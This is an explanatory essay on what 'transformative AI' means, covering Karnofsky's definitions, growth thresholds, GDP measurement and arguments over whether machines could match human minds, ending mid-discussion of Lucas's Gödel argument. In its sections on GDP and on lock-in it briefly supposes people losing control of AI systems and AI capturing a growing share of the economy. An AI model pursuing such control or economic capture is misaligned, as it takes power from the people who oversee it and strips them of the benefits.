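# Transformative AI: what the term means and whether such AI is possible in principle

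## What is transformative AI, and what is claimed when it is called possible?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) whose effects on the world would be comparable to, or larger than, those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term classifies AI systems by their effects, whereas older terms, most famously artificial general intelligence (AGI), classify them by ability, usually compared with a person's. Holden Karnofsky gave the term this meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while choosing causes for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving.

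The term has spread from philanthropy to AI companies and economics. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, describes its mission in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as seeing the world safely through transformative AI. Economists held a conference on the subject at Stanford in September 2025, and *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2025) summarises the papers. Much of this work assumes that such AI is possible. That assumption has several parts, and people often confuse it with a forecast.

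### A definition for choosing causes

Karnofsky's companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explains that Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance meant how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. The organisation was also willing to back long shots with very large payoffs, so Karnofsky considered the largest impact he could imagine each cause having. For causes in American policy, this had reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For some causes, he thought it appropriate to compare the impact with that of the most significant developments in history. He expected most causes to fall far short of that standard, but thought AI might be an exception.

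The developments he had in mind were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both of which he thought permanently changed the nature of civilisation. New technologies and ideas largely drove both, and these came from human intelligence. A machine that supplied more of that intelligence might therefore cause another such change. A funder who reasons this way cares about how much a machine would change the world rather than how closely it resembles a human mind. A machine with very few human traits might change the world more than one with many.

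Karnofsky's short definition is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either of those revolutions. He conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgement, and added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
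- AI systems that could perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of total world wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, advanced enough to be itself the main driver of such a transition.

"Without human help" describes what the systems could do, not how laboratories would organise their work. Karnofsky thought that scientists and machines together might well make faster progress than machines alone. The date in the jobs criterion matters because, if people move into new occupations as machines take over the old ones, a threshold of "most jobs" with no year attached keeps getting harder to reach. The science criterion is about AI that makes inventions, while the technology criterion treats AI as the invention itself.

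Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. For example, machines might be able to do half the world's paid work for about what human workers cost, while law and custom kept them out of most workplaces. Those machines would meet the jobs criterion in the detailed definition without causing the revolution that the short definition requires.

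Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the definition describes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Later writers have tried to quantify the change, for example as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

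Other authors have also used the term to mean different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counts as radical. Another covered AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which defines the term by ability and excludes the most powerful systems. For a survey of experts, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, chose AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. This definition requires machines to have actually taken over the work, whereas Karnofsky's similar jobs criterion requires only that they could do it.

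### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

Karnofsky compared his term with three others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. AGI, in the definition Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human being can. High-level machine intelligence is a term from surveys of experts, which have defined it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about a machine able to practise most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a much more demanding definition, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They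 also told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Only the later definition includes a condition on price, and neither specifies how such machines would affect the world.

Transformative AI is for the most part the least restrictive of these terms. A superintelligence or an AGI could do most jobs, so it would probably count as transformative. Karnofsky noted in a footnote to his essay that it might not if it cost more than employing people, but he thought this a minor discrepancy because computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

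AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and thereby speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system might be bad at running a shop or settling a family quarrel, and so not be AGI, but it would still be transformative. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky named this kind of AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and said it might be a collection of systems with different roles. He introduced the name partly to avoid what he called the unnecessary baggage of the debate over AGI.

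Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so the definition doesn't need to mention consciousness. If a machine designs a vaccine, the vaccine works equally well whether or not the machine felt anything while designing it. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that people would ask what happens if an AI has no feelings or cannot love, and that the definition was meant to leave all such matters open. Whether a machine could suffer is a serious moral question, but a separate one. Someone might still argue that a machine without consciousness could never do a scientist's work, but that is an objection about the machine's abilities and deserves an answer on those terms.

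Cotra also admitted that defining transformative AI by its effects has the drawback of not describing the machine itself. For her own forecasting, she had to replace this definition with something more concrete, a single trained model that would bring about the transition if people deployed many copies of it.

### Possible, likely and soon

Calling transformative AI possible in principle means that no law of logic, physics or economics rules it out. Whether anyone will ever build it, and when, are separate questions. People arguing about AI often confuse the three.

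In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) agreed that AGI is possible and likely, but put the chance of *transformative* AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They defined this as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. To get the figure, they multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before it. They gave 60% to the invention of the right algorithms, 40% to a way for machines to learn faster than people do, and 16% to running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. Those three steps bring the total down to about 4%. Good, cheap robots (60%) and a large enough expansion of chip and power production (46%) bring it to about 1%. The other five steps, which bring it to 0.4%, are avoiding derailment by regulation, a delay prompted by the AI itself, war, pandemic and economic depression.

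Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves remarked that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities will almost inevitably produce a low number. The result is also only as good as the claim that each step is necessary and properly conditional on the others. But none of the ten probabilities is zero, so the estimate does not rule out transformative AI. An invasion of Taiwan could delay such AI by many years without showing that it was impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave substantially higher odds for the years after 2043.

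The opposite mistake is to infer that transformative AI is likely because it is possible. Karnofsky warned that being unable to prove that a probability is very low does not show that it is reasonably high. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but he based that estimate on separate evidence, mainly long discussions with technical advisers about the state of AI research. In his 2021 essay, he noted that the year of arrival could turn out to be "Never".

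A forecaster has good reason to settle possibility before the rest. Any forecast of an arrival date spreads probability over the coming years and leaves some for "never". If a law of nature forbade the thing, all of the probability would belong on "never", and no trend in chip prices or investment could move it. Where the matter is in doubt, the doubt sets a ceiling:

P(arrival by year *t*) = P(possible) × P(arrival by year *t*, given that it is possible)

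Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that some law of nature rules out transformative AI cannot consistently give it more than an 80% chance of arriving by any date, however distant.

Arguments about whether transformative AI is possible also draw on what people know of computation, brains and economies, and they can hold even when forecasts of its arrival shift by a decade or more. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date moved to 2047, though the laws of physics and economics had not changed.

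Whether transformative AI is possible matters even to people who make no forecast. At the Stanford conference, Brynjolfsson asked the economists to assume that the technology exists and work out what would follow in their own fields. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that both the timeline and the feasibility of such AI are uncertain, but argued that the exercise was justified because the probability is not zero. This kind of analysis doesn't need a date, but it would have little practical use if the technology could not exist.

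### Capability, cost and impact

In its fullest form, the statement that transformative AI is possible combines three claims. The capability claim is that a machine could do the intellectual work that people do. The cost claim is that it could do this work with obtainable hardware and energy, for about the price of human labour. The impact claim is that machines that did this work affordably would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

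*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes between forecasts of when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The study's distinctions concern when each stage happens, whereas the three claims concern whether each step can happen at all. Cost also has to be considered separately, because a machine can exist in a laboratory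 and be far too expensive to put to work.

Along the jobs route, the argument fails if any one of the claims is false. If machines cannot do the work, their cost doesn't matter. If they can do a lawyer's work but only at a thousand times a lawyer's fee, law firms will go on hiring lawyers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make this distinction when they say that even "expensive superhuman AGI" would not meet their standard, and they give the step about running costs the lowest probability of their ten. Even capable, affordable machines do not guarantee a revolution. In a paper for the Stanford conference, the economist Ben Jones argued that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation. Economists use the term bottlenecks for tasks or inputs like these, which stay scarce and hold back total output however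 cheap everything else becomes. If the bottlenecks are tight enough, cheap machine scientists would bring a welcome improvement but not a revolution.

The evidence for each claim comes from different fields, and an argument can strongly support one claim without supporting the others. Agrawal and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying of the human brain, "It is made of meat, but it's a computer." In their view, AI's transformative potential rests on the idea that intelligence is a physical process, which engineers could in principle replicate. If Kahneman was right, that is good support for the capability claim, but it does not establish what the replica would cost to run or what an economy full of replicas would look like.

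Karnofsky's other two criteria require much less capability. A proof that AI will never match people at every task would rule out AGI, but not AI that meets either of these criteria.

An AI limited to a single field of science would have to do what scientists do in developing one decisive technology, but could be useless elsewhere. Karnofsky's candidates for such a technology included very cheap and clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and the ability to understand and modify the human body and brain. The condition on cost is also looser. An invention only has to be made once, so the AI could cost many times a scientist's salary and still be worth running. But the impact claim is harder to defend, because it requires that some technology within reach of research would rival the industrial revolution once adopted, and that experiments and regulators would not hold it up indefinitely.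 Jones's analysis is some evidence against this route, since he found that broad coverage of tasks matters more than narrow superintelligence.

Surveillance requires even less ability. Karnofsky imagined AI that reduces the labour of interpreting large amounts of data, which takes perception and sorting but no scientific talent. The AI would have to be cheap, because its effect comes from watching far more people than anyone could pay human analysts to watch. He was unsure whether the result would count as transformative, and said it would depend on the details. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judged that widespread surveillance was already feasible for anyone with enough money. They thought it might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, though whether it did would depend more on politics than on technology. Even so, they thought such effects fell far short of an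 agricultural or industrial revolution.

Autonomous weapons raise the same doubt. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point to nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare and international relations but did not spread through the economy as steam power and electricity did. A new weapon could likewise transform one domain and leave most of life unchanged. Anyone who argues that autonomous weapons would make AI transformative has to explain how the change would spread from warfare to the rest of civilisation.

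## How large a change would count as transformative?

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution, so the definition's meaning depends on how much that revolution changed. Writers have tried to specify how large a change must be by charting the historical record, sorting changes into levels, or choosing a rate of economic growth. Their answers differ so much that the same future can be transformative by one standard and fall well short of another.

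### Six measures of the industrial revolution

Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, collected estimates from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE for six measures of human well-being and power:

- life expectancy at birth
- gross domestic product (GDP) per person, GDP being the value of everything an economy produces in a year
- the share of people living in extreme poverty
- energy capture, meaning the food, fuel and raw materials that people use, in kilocalories per person per day
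- war-making capacity, a score devised by the historian Ian Morris, which stands in for technology in general
- the share of people living in a democracy

Before industrialisation, average life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years higher than its pre-industrial peak. World GDP per person stayed between roughly $90 and $200 (in 1990 dollars) until 1800, then rose to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. On these figures, average income rose more than thirtyfold in two centuries.

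When Muehlhauser put all six measures on one chart, the lines ran almost flat for 2,800 years and bent sharply soon after 1800. He estimated that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's population and the Second World War 2.9%, yet neither changed the long-run course of any of the measures. In his note on Open Philanthropy's definition, he said that the Scientific Revolution and the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" were also much smaller changes. A future breakthrough could also be too small to count as transformative. He cited an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, and less in the rest of the world.

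The low ranking of the later industrial revolutions is disputable. Most of the rise in income came after 1900, and one could credit much of it to electricity and the internal combustion engine instead of steam. Muehlhauser assumed, for convenience, that the industrial revolution caused the whole change, and said this was "quite plausibly wrong". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this problem by using "industrial revolution" for the entire shift to self-sustaining growth, which steam power only began. On that reading, AI would have to start a new era of growth rather than be one more great invention within the present era.

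The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West, and Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties. But the contrast between the periods before and after 1800 is so large that moderate errors in the data would not remove it.

A change on this scale can be for the worse. Muehlhauser found no disaster in recorded history that had set humanity back by as much as the industrial revolution advanced it. He guessed that he would start to worry seriously about such a reversal if a catastrophe killed 15% of the world's population within three decades. He added that a global authoritarian regime might be such a reversal even with far fewer deaths. AI that brought about either outcome could therefore count as transformative.

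### Levels of irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that a single comparison with the industrial revolution left out important smaller changes. They proposed three levels of transformative change, all of which must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo the change even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this requirement because getting rid of it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people.

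- **Narrowly transformative AI** could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- **Transformative AI** could irreversibly change most important aspects of life and society. A rise in productivity across the economy would be one sign of it, and the parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
- **Radically transformative AI** could do all this and also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

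Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the highest of these levels. A business writer who compares AI to electricity and a philanthropist who compares it to the industrial revolution may both call it transformative but expect very different futures.

Irreversibility alone does not show how large a change is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is locked in, but most people would not call its effects revolutionary. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change). Neither has a numerical cut-off, so two people could accept the scheme and still disagree about where a particular system belongs.

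### Growth thresholds

The threshold for transformative change can be set as a rate of economic growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the GDP of the whole world. By the estimates he uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be another tenfold increase.

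Davidson, who was checking whether economics gave any reason to dismiss Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, reports her definition as AI that drives world output to grow at about 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra herself speaks of systems "capable of" a tenfold acceleration, because growth went from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it. Systems that nobody had yet put to work could qualify under her wording but not under Davidson's, which requires growth to rise.

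Multiples like these depend heavily on the starting point. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold rise, while going from 0.03% to 3% is a hundredfold one, and estimates of ancient growth are too rough to choose between such baselines with confidence. In percentage points, the two rises are about one and three. If AI had to add as many points to growth as industrialisation did, instead of multiplying growth by the same factor, the threshold for the world economy would be around 4% to 6% a year, a small fraction of Davidson's.

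*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a smaller multiple and applies it to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, transformative AI increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity rises when an economy gets more out of the same workers and machines, whereas GDP also rises when there are more of them. The definition allows for several causes of the increase, including new goods, a sudden abundance of cognitive labour, and new kinds of organisation.

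Even this is a large change by the standards of ordinary economic debate. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Brynjolfsson's public bet with the economist Robert Gordon on whether American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year during the 2020s. The bet concerns labour productivity in private business, so the figure is not directly comparable, but it illustrates how small a difference economists usually argue about.

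The consulting firm Accenture has used "transformative" for a smaller change. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, mention a 2016 Accenture report that forecast "a transformative effect on growth", meaning a doubling of growth rates in developed countries up to 2035.

The threshold can also be defined without a growth rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats AI as a mere tool while production still requires human cognitive work, because the scarcity of that work limits what AI can add. It considers AI transformative once human cognitive work is no longer essential. Growth will probably accelerate as a result, but the definition does not require it.

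The description that Brynjolfsson gave economists at the 2025 Stanford conference also contains no economic figure. He borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Agrawal and colleagues explain that this means millions of AI systems, each at least as good as the smartest people alive at almost any kind of mental work, and 10 to 100 times as fast. The phrase describes only what the systems can do, so the conference's authors had to work out how much the economy would change.

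### What the growth rates amount to

Annual percentages make the thresholds look closer together than they are, because growth compounds. If output grows at an annual rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, and after 15 years it is (1 + *g*)¹⁵ times its starting level.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 29.2 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2.1 |
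| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51.2 |

An economy growing at 2.4% a year would be about a third larger by the time a child born today started secondary school. At 30% a year, it would be more than twenty times larger.

The same arithmetic shows how strict the 30% threshold is. Average income rose about thirty-three-fold between 1800 and 2000. With a constant population, growth of 30% a year would match that in 13 years, growth of 15% in 25 years, and growth of 5% in about 72 years, still much faster than the original two centuries. Someone who reads "comparable to the industrial revolution" as a statement about the total change could therefore accept 5% growth, provided it lasted. The 30% figure requires the change in the *rate* of growth to be comparable, and growth at that rate would soon produce a much larger total change than the industrial revolution did.

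### One future, several verdicts

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030, labelled modest, substantial and extreme, but assigns them no probabilities. In its model, without AI, GDP grows by 2% a year and productivity by 1%. The productivity figure comes from the record since the Second World War. The table gives the paper's growth figures for 2030 and applies the thresholds to them.

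| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| *Does GDP growth at least double (4%)?* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Does productivity growth reach three to five times its average (3% to 5%)?* | No | No | Yes |
| *Does GDP growth reach 20% to 30%?* | No | No | No |
| *Does GDP growth exceed 30%?* | No | No | No |
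| *Does human cognitive work stop being essential?* | No | No | No |

(The growth figures are changes in logarithms. In ordinary annual terms 15.4% is about 16.6%, which alters none of the answers.)

In the substantial scenario, GDP grows faster than the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, and Korinek and colleagues consider AI more significant than the internet. The scenario passes the test of doubled growth, and it adds 3.4 percentage points, about as many as industrialisation did on the higher estimate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would probably place it at their middle level, alongside electricity, if the change proved irreversible. But its productivity growth is only 2.3 times the average.

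Comparing the scenario's GDP growth of 5.4% with a productivity growth threshold of 3% to 5% would lead to the wrong conclusion that it passes. The result also depends on the historical average used. If that average were below about 0.77% instead of 1%, productivity growth of 2.3% would reach the lower end of the threshold range.

In the extreme scenario, productivity grows at more than seven times its average rate, well above the threshold that Korinek helped set. GDP grows about twice as fast as productivity, mainly because businesses also accumulate capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. GDP growth is 7.7 times the rate without AI, which is still short of both Cotra's tenfold acceleration and Davidson's 30%. Both thresholds also apply to the whole world, so a boom confined to the United States would not meet them at any plausible growth rate.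 People still do about half of today's cognitive work in this scenario, and output still depends on that work because the model treats different tasks as complements.

Whether the extreme scenario would be radically transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense depends on what happens after 2030, when the model ends. GDP in that year is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If growth then fell back to 2%, the gain would equal about fourteen years of ordinary growth, which would hardly show on Muehlhauser's chart. If growth continued at 15.4%, output would double every four and a half years and grow thirty-three-fold by the early 2050s. Some definitions therefore include a minimum duration. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth published in Asterisk, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least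 a decade.

### Is GDP the right measure?

Most of these thresholds rely on GDP or on statistics derived from it, and GDP misses much of what AI might do. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that signs of transformation will be hard to see in current statistics. National accounts largely omit free digital services and record improvements in personalised services poorly. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid human one, measured output can fall even though the pupil learns more. Coyle and Poquiz also point to firms' cross-border use of AI services and to changes in how firms organise work. They recommend more detailed statistics on tasks and outcomes.

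A very successful invention's measured contribution to GDP can even shrink. The Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* gives the example of a drug that comes off patent. Its price falls towards the cost of making it, and its contribution to GDP collapses while patients go on benefiting. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* works through a more surprising example, in which full automation and new goods leave GDP growing at only about 1.5% a year. This low figure is not explained by the usual complaint about new goods, that GDP ignores the benefit to buyers who would have paid more than the asking price.

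How much measurement error matters depends on the threshold. If statisticians missed one percentage point of productivity growth caused by AI, a true rate of 3.3% would appear as 2.3%, wrongly placing the economy below the three-to-five-times range. An error of that size could not hide growth of 30%. The automation example suggests that a large change in what people buy might hide it, but that example was constructed to show a possibility and does not measure any real economy.

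GDP can also rise quickly without most people gaining much. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% above its path without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5% above it, and nearly all of the increase goes to the owners of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes a bleaker possibility, in which the AI itself captures a growing share of the economy and people get none of the benefit of faster growth. A growth threshold does not distinguish such an economy from one in which everyone prospers. GDP also might not reflect the end of democracy, which would reverse one of Muehlhauser's other measures.

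Growth statistics can lag behind a transformative change. Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain from about 1760 to 1830, yet world income per person had reached only 300 dollars by 1850, after growing less than 1% a year since 1800. An observer in 1830 with perfect world statistics would have seen little sign of what was coming. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that we should expect disappointing productivity figures while an economy restructures itself around a transformative technology. A country of geniuses could have a similarly delayed effect. In a chapter for the Stanford conference, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that firms would underuse their new geniuses at first, because most workflows avoid the unusual problems that geniuses are good at solving.

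Such delays matter more because the outcome might be settled before they end. A government could use AI to gain a lasting military advantage, or people could lose control of the AI systems. Either event could determine the course of the next century while GDP was still growing at 2%. Muehlhauser allowed for this when he explained Open Philanthropy's forecast. He meant that there was a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would be more or less "locked in" by the end of the forecast period, though not necessarily felt by then.

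If transformative AI is defined by what it locks in, people living through the change may disagree about whether it can still be reversed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone settled for "practically" irreversible because it is so hard to be sure that a change is irreversible even in theory. A growth threshold gives a more definite answer, but possibly years after it has become too late to change the outcome.

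## Could a machine in principle do everything a human mind does?

AI can carry an economy past a growth threshold only if machines can do the work. The usual reason for thinking they could is that the brain is itself a computer. Agrawal and colleagues recount that Kahneman, at a 2017 economics conference, called it a computer made of meat and added that "there is no magic there". He doubted that people do very much that computers would not eventually do too.

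His remark compresses an argument of several steps, and people who reject the conclusion reject different steps. Written out, it runs:

1. A physical system, the brain together with the body and surroundings it depends on, produces human thought and everything people do by thinking.
2. A computer could calculate the relevant behaviour of that system accurately enough.
3. A computer that did so, with suitable means of sensing and acting, would match human intellectual performance.
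4. So a computer could do the intellectual work that people do.

Premise 1 is "no magic". The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because a purely physical thing might still behave in ways that no computer could reproduce. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition if "performance" means the proofs, diagnoses and designs that people produce, and not what it feels like to produce them.

The words "accurately enough" make premise 2 easier to defend. An engineer's answers vary from day to day, and a simulation whose answers differed from the engineer's by no more than that would be just as useful. If the argument works, it shows that there is at least one way to build a capable machine. Engineers could still find another that looks nothing like a brain.

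### What the Church–Turing thesis supports

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed definitions of calculation by rule. Turing's definition used an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. The Church–Turing thesis holds that such a machine can compute any function that an idealised person with unlimited time and paper could compute by following a mechanical procedure. An ordinary computer with enough memory can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so the thesis applies to ordinary computers too.

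The thesis is about a clerk following rules, so it supports premise 2 only indirectly. Once someone has written down a rule for how the brain's state changes, a general-purpose computer can follow that rule, whatever the computer is made of. The thesis does not settle whether the brain follows any such rule, which is a question about nature.

A stronger, physical version of the thesis does address that question. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who believe that AGI is impossible, describe it in order to reject it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He showed that a classical Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems, and he introduced the universal quantum computer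 as the machine that can. If his principle is true and the brain is a finitely realisable physical system, premise 2 follows, at least for a quantum computer.

Ordinary computers can approximate quantum systems, though the time they need may grow exponentially with the size of the system. If a brain relied on delicate quantum effects throughout, simulating it might therefore be possible in principle but take far too long in practice, which would be a problem for the claim that the amount of computation required is manageable.

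Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a proven theorem. They are right, but premise 2 requires only that brains can be simulated approximately, not that every physical system can be simulated perfectly. To refute premise 2, a critic has to identify something in the brain that affects what people say and do and that no calculation could approximate.

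### Emulation and evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument from the brain into a prediction. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, and "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. He then argues:

1. The human brain is a machine.
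2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeaters" to mean anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. None of these defeaters affects whether AI is possible in principle.

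For the first premise, Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He bases the second premise on the claim that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and on the steady growth of knowledge about biological machines. How far brain emulation has progressed is a separate question that matters for cost. The third premise follows from his definitions, since an emulation replicates human behaviour and he counts that as AI.

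The most direct objection is that the brain is not a machine. A dualist might hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what people do in a way no machine could copy. Chalmers found little evidence for the strong form of dualism this objection requires, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled. His assessment is more telling because he is himself sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness.

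His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared the situation with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects demonstrated long before engineers achieved it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a gap in this reasoning. Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Every evolved civilisation would still find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, because there are no such civilisations on the planets where it did not. A survey of lottery winners would likewise find that every respondent's ticket had won. We therefore cannot infer from human evolution alone whether intelligence is easy or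 nearly impossible to evolve.

How much this weakens the argument from evolution depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is unresolved. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours theories that predict more observers like oneself, Shulman and Bostrom find strong support for the view that intelligence evolves easily, though on grounds so abstract that some people will distrust them. Under the main alternatives, the answer depends on details such as when particular abilities appeared and how often they evolved independently. The two conclude that this evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many specific ways it could have been that hard. On balance, they think evolution should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

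Their objection is about how hard intelligence is to find, not whether it is possible. Even if human intelligence took a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, it shows that a physical system can do science. Engineers also have a working example to study, which evolution lacked. However, the evolutionary argument doesn't show that a *digital computer* could do the same, so premise 2 is still necessary.

### What an objection would rule out

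Claims that AI cannot match people come in different strengths, and their authors do not always make clear which one they are defending.

- *No machine can.* No artefact of any kind or material could match human intellectual performance.
- *No digital computer can.* Some other artefact might succeed, for example by using a physical process that no program can reproduce.
- *No present method will.* A digital computer might succeed, but only with techniques that nobody has yet invented.

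Human-level AI would be impossible in principle only if no machine could do everything a human mind does. If only digital computers were incapable of this, engineers would need a different kind of hardware, which might take centuries to develop. An obstacle to present methods is compatible with the argument from the brain, though it could matter a great deal for forecasts.

### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that computers cannot match people uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply step by step. The theorem applies to any such system F that is strong enough for simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved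 G, F would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. Gödel also showed that F cannot prove the sentence of arithmetic that expresses F's own consistency.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that minds are not machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which disputes his conclusion, quotes his summary of the theorem, in which he describes the unprovable formulae as ones "which we can see to be true". His argument runs:

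1. Suppose that I am a machine, so that some formal system F produces all the mathematics I can do.
2. F cannot prove its sentence G.
3. I can see that G is true.
4. So I can do something that F cannot, and I am not F.

The same reasoning would apply to any other machine that someone proposed. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at book length.

The disputed step is the third. A person can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. He could plausibly know this about a simple system in a logic textbook. But F is supposed to be a complete description of one man's mathematical reasoning, which might run to billions of lines, and nobody could establish by inspecting it that it never leads to a contradiction.

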